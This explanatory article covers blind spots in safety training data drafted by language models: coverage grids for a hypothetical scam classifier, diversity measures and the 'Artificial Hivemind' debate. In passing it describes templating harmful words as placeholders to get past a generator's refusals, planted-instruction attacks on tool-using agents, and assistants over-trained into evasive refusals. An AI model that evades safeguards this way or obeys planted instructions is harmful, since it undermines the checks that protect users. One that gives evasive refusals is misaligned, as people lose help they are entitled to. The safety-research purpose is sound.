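# Blind spots in safety training data written with a model's help

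## How a model helps write safety training data

Safety training data is the set of examples that teach a language model which requests that could lead to harm it should refuse, which it should answer, and how to word its responses. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a vast body of writing (pretraining). At that point the model will continue almost any text, including a ransom note. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), which includes the safety data.

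People used to write nearly all safety training examples. Now language models draft many of them, and people edit, choose or approve the drafts. The drafting model is called the *generator*, and the resulting dataset is an *assisted dataset*. A *blind spot* is a kind of case that the generator omits or misjudges. The dataset then omits or misjudges it too, and the next model may learn the same gap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives blind spots as the usual reason why a generator fails to produce the specific scenarios a developer needs.

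### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

A *demonstration* is a request together with the response the developer would like to see. For the safety part of *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of training examples, team members wrote harmful requests themselves and had a model, Qwen3-VL-235B, write the safe responses. Fine-tuning on such pairs works by prediction. The training program goes through each response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), reads off the probability the model gives that token, and adjusts the model's internal weights so that the probability rises. Put as a formula, it reduces

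loss = −Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token of every response in the dataset. A stock phrase that turns up in four thousand responses enters that sum four thousand times. A kind of request that the dataset lacks does not enter it at all. The model will still do something when a user makes that request, but what it does depends on pretraining and on whatever the neighbouring examples happened to teach.

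A model can learn more from those neighbours than the developer meant. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions. Training a model to follow that rule even when it doesn't serve the user might produce a model that puts covering itself ahead of the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding and report no experiment.

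A *preference comparison* consists of a request, two responses and a verdict on which is better. Developers train a preference model on many such comparisons. The model gives any response a score r, typically so that the predicted chance of response A beating response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The assistant then writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), most safety pipelines use demonstrations and preference training after pretraining.

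The remaining form is the *labelled example*, which is used to train a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a request or a response is harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on examples that people labelled. They marked each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe, and also marked each response as compliance or refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then assigned one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe item.

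Labels also reflect decisions that can't be seen in any single example. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for guard models, includes 29,048 examples with human labels. For 3,840 of them (13%), the majority verdict was "needs caution". The team trained its guard models to be permissive and counted all of these examples as safe.

### The production line

Suppose a team wants a guard model that recognises help with financial scams. It needs 10,000 request-and-response pairs, half harmful and half harmless. A pair counts as harmful if the response would help someone carry out a scam, so a request for a fake bank message followed by a refusal counts as harmless. The project and its numbers are invented.

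People must first decide what the classifier is for, which kinds of scam belong in the data, and whether, for example, a debt collector's letter with an empty legal threat counts as a scam. A generator can propose a list of scam types in seconds, but people decide whether the list is right. Their method may also narrow the list without anyone discussing whether it should. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) started one branch of their dataset from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests. They dropped its contextual and copyright categories because the prompts alone do not define those harms and because their technique handled them poorly.

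Next, a person writes instructions and a few example requests, and the generator drafts more like them. But a generator that has had safety training often refuses to draft harmful requests, or even to translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues used templates to avoid these refusals. Their generator, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, replaced the words that made a request harmful with a placeholder such as "illicit substance", translated the now harmless sentence, and then filled in the placeholder. From 2,500 English requests they obtained about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request in each language.

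The growth came from varying each starting request. The harmful placeholders received over 2.8 million distinct fillings, which gives the dataset *diversity*, meaning that its items differ from one another. Varying the requests may not improve *coverage*, the share of the relevant kinds of case that a dataset contains in useful numbers, because new fillings are unlikely to supply a kind of harm that has no counterpart among the 2,500 starting requests.

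For the responses, the scam team needs refusals, ordinary helpful answers and answers that really would help a fraudster. A generator can write all of these, if the team has access to one that doesn't refuse. It can also revise its own work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which Claude drafts a user's request and reviews it, then drafts a response and rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Humans mostly contribute the guidance in that pipeline.

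A human editor may rewrite a model's draft from the second sentence on, fix one implausible detail, or just click "approve". People can read everything in a small dataset. *Multi-SFT* divides 520 prompts among five languages, and its team reviewed every generated pair. Nobody can read 1.8 million prompts, so Neuwinger and colleagues relied on model judges, with 600 human judgments as a check.

Then each pair needs a label. People may assign it unaided, a model may propose one for people to confirm, or a rule may assign it without human review. *Aegis2.0* includes 5,200 prompts with synthetic refusals, all automatically labeled "safe". This is sensible as long as the responses actually refuse. When people confirm a model's proposed label, the proposal can bias their judgment towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

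Models can also write the reasoning behind a harm label. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 each interaction with its correct label, had it write out the reasoning, and used the results to train guard models. This method depends on the label being correct, because a model given a wrong one could easily write a plausible defence of it. Even with correct labels, the researchers found the reasoning noisy enough to need several rounds of filtering and regeneration.

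Filtering removes what the team does not want to train on. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual steps as deleting near-duplicates, discarding text that a reference model flags as incoherent or out of place, checking the format, and having a judge model score what is left. People set the thresholds. They would benefit from reading some of the discarded text too, since a reference model can flag a clumsy message from a real fraudster as out of place.

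Training is automatic once people have chosen the mix of data. The new model can then generate drafts for the next dataset, so a blind spot that remains after one round can affect the drafts in the next.

### Why developers moved the writing to models

The largest published example of the older practice is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers to red team an AI assistant, which means talking with it and trying to get it to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, so the same session produced both attacks and preference comparisons. The workers produced 38,961 attacks in total.

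Having people write the attacks did not guarantee breadth. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 of the workers. The instructions also encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, which was considerate but may well have resulted in few attacks on the most repellent subjects.

Cost is the reason developers most often give for automating. Most of these workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per five conversations, so pay for the whole collection came to roughly $60,000 to $75,000. A large laboratory can afford that once, but can't easily afford to repeat it every time the policy changes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives altering the objective without collecting new human labels as one of its motives. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes human-annotated data as expensive,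 hard to scale and slow to adapt. Its fully automated loop of attack prompts, preference data and training improved safety by 12.41% on small models, with as little as one eleventh of the data that human-supervised baselines used.

Developers also want to limit people's exposure to harmful material. Workers on Ganguli's project reported that they enjoyed the task and felt no significant distress, but they had chosen their own subjects and received warnings beforehand. Those protections are weaker for someone who must approve several hundred drafts a day on a fixed list of harms.

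Models had begun to write attacks a little earlier. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that model-written questions were about as difficult and diverse as those written by paid human adversaries. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's, and the researchers concluded that people and models find different failures and complement each other.

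In Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic went much further and replaced human harmlessness labels with 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a randomly drawn principle, and revised it. The team repeated the critique and revision up to four times per request, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of responses, and another model chose the less harmful response in each pair according to a principle. The team then trained a preference model on these choices.

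People wrote 42,496 of the initial requests, and a model wrote 140,335. For the final reinforcement learning, the team added another 491,142 model-written red-team prompts, which reduced the human-written share to about 6%.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. This is the best early evidence that model-written data can beat hurried human work, but some of the gain probably reflects better instructions, which human labellers could also have followed. The earlier labellers had picked the more harmless response, and so had rewarded evasive answers like "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer an explanation over an evasion.

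The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even where the revision improved the answer. With too much training, the assistant also began to answer most hostile prompts by telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Anthropic still uses this approach, and now uses it more widely. *Claude's new constitution*, a January 2026 announcement, states that Claude uses the constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data: texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Models from a single family can therefore write the requests, write the responses and rank them. Anthropic still pays people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

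### Three ways a blind spot arises

The generator may omit a kind of case entirely. In the scam project, for example, it might write thousands of requests about fake banks, fake lovers and fake investments, but none about recovery scams, in which a fraudster offers to recover victims' lost money for a fee. The classifier would then learn about recovery scams only through their similarity to other scams. Kutasov and colleagues report a real gap of this kind at Anthropic, where nearly all the harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools.

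The generator may also write a case in only one style. Its romance-scam requests might all be polite, complete sentences that state their purpose, such as asking for a message that persuades a widow to send money. An actual fraudster might paste in half a chat and type "make her answer". A count by topic would show that the dataset covers romance scams, but the classifier has seen only requests that state their purpose.

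The generator can also draft a case and mislabel it. For example, a user asks for a letter telling an heir to pay a "release fee" before an inheritance can go through. The generator writes the letter, classifies the exchange as estate paperwork and labels it harmless.

Human review is best placed to catch the inheritance letter, because a reviewer can see the request, the response, and the label that does not fit them. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts who were native or fluent speakers do this kind of check on prompts that had already been through model judges. The experts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Not every disputed label was a mistake, since some softened or fictional prompts still read as harmful and raters pointed out that context could change the verdict, but the check did reveal the disagreement. The same 600 judgments could not reveal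 a kind of request that was missing from the dataset.

Further review can correct wrong labels, but it doesn't add missing cases. Suppose the generator mislabelled 300 of the 10,000 scam pairs and a reviewer catches two-thirds of the errors. That leaves 100, and a second reviewer with the same hit rate, whose misses are independent of the first's, would leave about 33. After both reviews, the dataset would still contain no recovery scams. The courteous romance scams are an intermediate case, because each is acceptable on its own and the fault shows only when someone compares fifty of them. A reviewer will notice that recovery scams are missing only if they already know the scam exists, perhaps from a bank's complaint files or from a relative who paid the fee.

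## Deciding which situations the data must cover

A reviewer who has never heard of recovery scams can still notice that the data omits them if they are on a list of situations to cover. The list should be written before the generator drafts anything, because once drafts exist, people tend to judge those drafts instead of looking for what is missing. Besides harms, the list should cover the settings in which requests will arrive, the kinds of people who will send them, the languages and the formats. A list of harms alone would not have exposed the gap in Claude 4's safety data, which covered only chat.

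### A grid for the scam project

Suppose the scam team settles on eight kinds of scam: fake bank messages, romance, investment, inheritance fees, fake jobs, parcel-delivery texts, family emergencies and, thanks to a colleague who has read a bank's complaint files, recovery scams. It expects requests in five settings: a general chat assistant, an email-writing tool, a customer-service bot, a coding assistant, and an agent that can send messages by itself. It wants the classifier to work in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. Crossing the three lists gives

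8 scams × 5 settings × 6 languages = 240 cells

Each cell is a specific situation, such as someone asking an email-writing tool, in Hindi, for help with a recovery scam. Spreading 10,000 items evenly puts about 42 in each cell, or 21 harmful and 21 harmless. The team should check that balance cell by cell, because if most of the Hindi items are harmful, the classifier may learn to treat Hindi itself as suspicious.

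The team can spread the items unevenly across cells. A minimum of 20 per cell takes 4,800 items, and the other 5,200 can go where fraud is most common or does the most damage. There is no general rule for the minimum, but one way to find it is to train on 10, 20 and 40 items per cell and see where accuracy levels off.

The team should think carefully before dropping combinations that look absurd. A romance scam could involve a coding assistant, for example, if someone asked it for a script to keep forty online courtships going at once.

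Adding four types of user and three formats turns the 240 cells into 2,880, with three or four items in each. The team could instead cross only the lists whose combinations matter most and set overall quotas for the rest, such as at least 1,500 items containing a pasted conversation. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, takes a similar approach. Its plan lists 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of real-world harm, which make 1,120 possible combinations. The developers sampled from each list independently and controlled how often its categories came up. Most categories are therefore well represented, but any particular combination may be missing.

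### Counting what the generator wrote

With a grid in place, coverage becomes a number:

coverage = cells that reach the minimum ÷ cells in the plan

Suppose the team tells the generator only to write 10,000 varied items about scams, and a count then finds items in just 90 of the 240 cells. Those could be all 40 English cells, 26 of the Spanish ones, and 24 spread across the 160 cells for the other four languages. Every scam and every language might still appear in the totals. The occupied cells would hold an average of 111 items each, so someone reading at random would see plenty of variety and have no reason to suspect that 150 situations have no examples. If only 60 of the 90 cells reach the minimum of 20 items, coverage is 25%.

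Before requesting more drafts, the team needs to know why a cell is empty. Perhaps nobody asked for drafts to fill it. If someone did, and the generator refused or replied in English, asking again won't help.

The same kind of count can show what an effort to fill gaps has achieved. *StepSafe* (2026), which presents a method for stopping AI agents before they do harm, sorted the unsafe agent runs in its training data by category, with and without 512 runs added through red-teaming. With the added runs, the share of reporting faults grew 7.9-fold and the share of incident-response failures 3.2-fold. Environmental harm and cases where the agent's governing instructions were defective remained essentially uncovered. Reports of such multiples should include the underlying counts, because a category can grow eightfold and still be small.

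Sorting examples consistently is difficult. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on language models in a grid of four targets (such as stealing information) and six techniques (such as planting instructions in a document the model will read). When two people sorted the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 80.5% of 200 attacks. With that much disagreement, three or four items in an otherwise empty cell may belong in a crowded cell nearby, so someone should read them before counting the cell as started.

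Iyer and colleagues built their grid to find out what public attack benchmarks leave untested. Gemini extracted attacks from 932 papers, and after merging duplicates the team had 2,521 distinct ones, which it arranged under 507 types. The researchers then read the documentation of three benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests:

- HarmBench reaches four cells, two of them only partly. All four concern getting a model to produce harmful text.
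- InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that use tools, both reach the same two cells. In these, planted instructions make the agent misuse its tools or leak information.

The first three benchmarks together cover 6 of the 24 cells. Three more (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add none. None of the six benchmarks includes attacks that make a service slow or very expensive to run, although researchers have published such attacks.

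The 25% figure counts every cell equally. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, the same benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the cells that researchers have studied most. Neither percentage measures how much real harm goes untested. Five of the grid's cells contain no attack type, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test one of these, the theft of information through planted instructions. A cell can evidently look empty because of how someone sorted the material.

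### Who should draw up the list

Many teams borrow their definitions of harm from existing datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing data, and they generally adopted its definitions of harm and rarely questioned them. Nineteen worked only with single-turn prompts, where the whole attack is one message. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, so practice inside the large AI companies may differ, but the public datasets that other teams reuse come largely from people like them.

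Borrowed lists can also be less varied than they look. One interviewee found that most of the 100-odd harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, were rewordings of the same few. Lists written from scratch can have gaps too. Another interviewee was building a dataset about social stigmas and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

Asking the generator for a list is the quickest option. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a model proposes ways items could differ, and a person or a model accepts or rejects each proposal. A model then expands the accepted ones into trees of increasingly fine categories. But a generator that never produces recovery scams when drafting may also leave them out when planning. The grid would then have no category for them, so a count of filled categories would show full coverage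 even though the data contains no recovery scams.

The best evidence on how far to trust a model with this job comes from *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google. The team had a model draft the top two levels of a taxonomy, which is a tree of categories, and had subject experts revise them. Eleven researchers then reviewed the result and agreed on its quality at least 90% of the time. The third and most specific level was harder, and even the experts disagreed about it. The team therefore fine-tuned a model on 2,576 expert-written entries to produce that level. In a blind review, experts judged 88% of its output accurate, compared with 60% before fine-tuning. So a model did well on the broad outline with some correction, but much worse on the detail without fine-tuning, and a missing kind of scam is likely to be at that detailed level.

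Rashid and colleagues then used the taxonomy, along with details from published sources, to write test questions about medical advice and self-harm. They put these to four mainstream models, which they do not name, and did the same with questions from a model without a taxonomy and with questions from existing human-written sets. Another model judged the answers. A medical answer failed if it gave no disclaimer, and a self-harm answer failed if it was harmful or risky. These are the average failure rates across the four models:

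| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a taxonomy | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Human-written sets | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large enough to matter to anyone who plans to ask a model to "write me varied harmful requests" and accept the result. The evidence for the comparison with human writers is weaker. The paper's headline result, a failure rate five times that on human-written questions, comes from one model on self-harm. On medical advice, another model failed almost equally often on both sets of questions (32.3% against 31.8%). The human self-harm questions also come from a paper about detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts, so they probably don't represent people's best attempts to make a chatbot fail.

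The comparison between two levels and three is the clearest test of the taxonomy itself, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The third level added a modest 4.9 percentage points on medical advice and 2.7 on self-harm. These results are for test questions, which Rashid and colleagues did not use to train a model. A set of questions can also produce many failures while covering only a few situations.

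An older approach leaves the list open and has a model extend it as the data grows. In *Data Advisor* (2024), Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues started with a few example requests, then had a model repeatedly update a short summary of the harms in the dataset, name a category missing from it, and write new requests for that category. They produced 10,000 requests this way and paired them with safe responses from another model. For comparison, they made 10,000 more with Self-Instruct, a standard method at the time, in which a model imitates a few examples drawn from the existing data.

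The researchers trained three small models on the Data Advisor set and on the Self-Instruct set, adding the same general-purpose data to both. On one test of harmful questions, Data Advisor raised the share of safe responses by 51.6 points on average and Self-Instruct by 41.5. On a second test, the gains were 31.3 and 26.7 points. The largest category difference in the first test was 24 points, in economic harm, which is encouraging for a project about scams.

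About 75% of the gaps the model named were new, and the rate fell only slightly, from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. But a new gap isn't necessarily important. The model had instructions to avoid words already on the list and to explore creatively, and it produced categories such as "Conceptual Discombobulation" and "Spatiotemporal Manipulation". A loop like this needs someone to remove the silly categories and, more importantly, a source outside the model that might supply sensible ones it hasn't named.

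### Whether a model knows its own weak points

A team could ask the generator where its drafts will be poor. The closest good evidence on whether it would answer accurately is about refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, along with paraphrases of those requests. Gondil then gave each model the same requests in fresh conversations and compared its predictions with what it did.

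Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, it fell to between 56% and 79%. GPT-5.2 was right 84.4% of the time on fraud, one of its two worst topics, and gave 80% of its wrong predictions the highest confidence rating. Newer models may do better, as Sonnet 4.5 did compared with Sonnet 4. But the scam team would still get its least reliable answers about borderline requests, which it most needs to ask about.

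The task was also easier than the team's. Each model only had to react to a request that someone else had thought of, and it could predict a refusal without knowing whether the refusal would be right. The team's task takes a different skill, because it requires naming a kind of scam that is missing from one's own drafts.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that a list of likely weak points from Gemini 3.1 Pro was generally less useful for getting past safeguards than a list derived from the internal workings of the models under attack. Despite the title, the study did not ask those models about their own weaknesses. A generator's account of its own weaknesses can supply candidates for the grid, but the team shouldn't assume a cell is fine because the generator didn't mention it.

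### Records, users and testers

Incident records and real user traffic can supply cases that neither the team nor the generator would have invented, though each is incomplete. A bank's complaint files describe scams that worked, including recent ones, but they record what the victim received and seldom what the fraudster typed into an AI system. User traffic contains the actual requests, clumsy wording included, but only from people who already use the product, so traffic from a tool that launched in English last month will contain little Arabic.

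Someone must still turn the raw material into categories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe two interviewees who did this in opposite orders. One fixed 22 categories before collecting any conversations, and the other collected conversations first and then grouped them into six types of risk. Fixed categories keep the work tied to its purpose but may miss unexpected harms, which categories drawn from the conversations can catch. The second approach depends more on the judgment of whoever does the grouping. This comparison rests on two people's accounts, and nobody measured which set of categories was more complete.

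For the scam project, it would make sense for fraud investigators to write the first list, since they know the trade, and for the generator to suggest finer categories under each heading. The team can then test the list against complaint files and user requests that were not used to write it.

The team may also hire testers to find cases that the generator misses, and the instructions they receive can affect which cases they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions gave only the general goal of making the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories.

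One study measured how testers' instructions affect the success of attacks on models. A model rewrote five real sets of instructions for human testers, adapting each to three areas of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then followed the 45 versions, making 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area, such as physical harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower area within it, and 17.3% when they added one specific harm. The choice of area mattered more than the level of detail. Changing the area shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

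Instructions with worked examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), and instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). But there were only five originals, so other differences between them could explain both results.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, because an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment does not establish that narrow instructions make people search narrowly. It had no human participants, and it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attackers tried. The scam team could easily test this by assigning half its testers to particular cells of its grid, telling the other half only what the classifier is for, and sorting what both groups find into the same grid.

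### Cases that nobody thought of

The main objection to planning with a grid is that it leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. Suppose nobody on the scam team mentioned money mules, people whom fraudsters recruit to pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. The dataset could fill all 240 cells, for 100% coverage, and still have no request for help with recruiting them. Using a model to compile the grid does not avoid the problem. Iyer and colleagues checked Gemini's reading of the papers and found that Gemini had missed 9 of 85 attacks, mostly lesser-known ones.

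The objection is correct, and counting inside the grid can't answer it, but the team can try to fit outside material into the grid. Suppose it takes 200 recent fraud reports from a police force that had no part in the planning, and 14 fit none of the eight kinds of scam. The team then knows that its list is incomplete, and it will probably learn about money mules from those 14 reports. It can also use the number of reports that didn't fit to estimate statistically how much is still missing. If all 200 fit, the team has mild reassurance, but only about the kinds of fraud that people report to that police force.

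Authors can also cover some situations they have not seen. Of the 507 attack types in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 106 appeared in none of the papers. The researchers added them from the wider security literature and by reasoning about what an attacker might try. Crossing lists produces some unseen situations automatically, such as the romance scam in the coding assistant, which nobody had to think of as a whole.

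A written grid also records what the team excluded. If the team leaves out Swahili because none of its members can read it, a company that wants to use the classifier in Kenya can learn about the gap from the plan before its customers discover it.

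## Getting varied drafts from a model

One cell of the scam team's grid needs about 21 harmful requests in which someone asks a general chat assistant, in English, for help with a family-emergency scam. If the team took the easiest route and sent the generator the same instruction 21 times, it would probably get 21 requests for a message from a grandson who has crashed a car and needs bail money by tonight. These would fill the cell but train the classifier on only one version of the scam.

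### Why the drafts come out alike

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Repeated calls give different texts only if the probabilities are spread out. If "grandson" has a 95% chance of appearing where the request names a relative, about 20 of the 21 requests will mention a grandson. Once the word is in the text, mentions of car crashes and bail become more likely too.

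A model often puts most of its probability on one answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A on all 200 calls. Other models are similarly skewed. Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

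Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. For some of the instructions Jang and colleagues tested, a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for making output more varied, attributes part of the loss of variety to training data and learned weights, which sampling settings such as temperature don't change.

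Much of the concentration comes from training after pretraining. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. They measured how far its answers were from the distributions they had asked for, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The pretrained model already matched the requested distributions poorly, and fine-tuning on demonstrations increased the distance about as much as preference training did.

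Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training has this effect because people who compare responses tend to favour familiar text. Training on their choices then makes familiar wording more likely, even when less familiar wording would be just as good. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B-v0.3, which was trained on demonstrations but not with reinforcement learning from human preferences, also did worse than its pretrained version in Jang and colleagues' tests.

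Seed examples, the sample requests that a person puts in the instructions, make the drafts even more alike. A model's probabilities depend on everything in its prompt, so three examples about polite fraudsters and lonely pensioners make more polite fraudsters and lonely pensioners likely. If the team uses those drafts as new seeds, the next batch will be even less varied. Drawing a few seeds at random for each call from a large pool of real requests works better. Even then, seeds mainly change which drafts are likely and may not spread the probabilities out. When Jang and colleagues added sample answers to their instructions, the average distance from the requested distributions fell only from 0.52 to 0.50.

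### How to measure variety

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or characters. One can compare two drafts by dividing the number of different n-grams they share by the number of different n-grams in the pair, which gives 1 for identical drafts and 0 for drafts with no n-grams in common. Averaging this score over all pairs is a quick test for stock phrases, but it doesn't detect paraphrase. "Write a text from her grandson asking for bail" and "draft a message where a jailed grandchild begs for cash" share few n-grams, even though they describe the same scam.

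The *compression ratio* is the size of the whole set of drafts divided by its size after ordinary file compression. Repeated text compresses well, so a high ratio indicates little variety. This measure also misses paraphrase, and both it and n-gram overlap are sensitive to length. Cutting drafts to a common length before comparing them reduces this bias but does not remove it.

*Mean embedding similarity* can detect some paraphrases. An embedding model turns each draft into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two drafts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

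cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The team averages similarity over all pairs of requests. But 21 requests about family-emergency scams share a subject and a format, so they will be similar even if they describe quite different tricks. A set with one dominant story and a few odd exceptions can also get the same average as a set with moderate variety throughout. Incoherent texts can make a set look varied too, because they have little in common.

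To count ideas more directly, a person or a model can sort the drafts into topics and compute the *effective number of topics*:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of topics is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each topic's share of the drafts and −Σ p ln p is the entropy. Fifty equally common topics have an effective number of 50. If one topic holds half the drafts and the other 49 share the rest evenly, the entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 98, or about 2.64, and the effective number is about 14. But 14 equally common topics also have an effective number of 14, so a report should give the largest topic's share as well. The result also depends on whether the person sorting the drafts counts a jailed grandson and a jailed nephew as one topic or two.

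None of these measures can detect a missing topic. If the scam data contained seven kinds of scam in equal numbers and no recovery scams, its effective number would be 7. If half the data were fake bank messages and the other seven kinds shared the rest equally, the effective number would be about 5.3, even though the data would include 714 items on recovery scams. The team should therefore count its grid cells first and use diversity measures to compare drafts within a cell.

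### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended writing, a broader test than random numbers and weekdays. They used 100 real user queries that each have many good answers, collected 50 responses to every query from each of 25 models, and compared the responses by embedding similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8.

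Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. In the best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time and found two main clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They concluded that developers may overestimate how much variety they gain by combining drafts from several models.

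Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the example and the standard of comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

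The responses formed one huge cluster with scattered exceptions, rather than the two clusters described, but that is hardly better for anyone who needs varied drafts. Many of the exceptions came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 responses that used only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86.

The criticism of the baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity of responses to unrelated queries, which is 0.1 to 0.2. They describe this in a caption as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline, and any two sensible answers to the same question would exceed it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.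 Jiang and colleagues' ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original reference point suggested.

Neither team had a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. In October 2026 they reported results for 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers and 50 responses from each of 23 open-weight models. They used the same embedding model as Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams, so the results can go side by side, though the prompts differ:

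| Pair of responses | Typical similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas from models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

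In all 13 languages, responses from a single model were more alike than answers from different people. The result also held with two other embedding models and with n-gram overlap, which was 0.275 for a single model and 0.133 for people. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every response to 500 characters barely changed the gap.

Comparing 50 attempts by one model with single answers from three people is a little unfair. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and the gap in variety was then smaller but still present in 12 languages. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike than the models'. Overall, the models' answers were more alike in languages they translated into well, so better language skills may not fix the problem.

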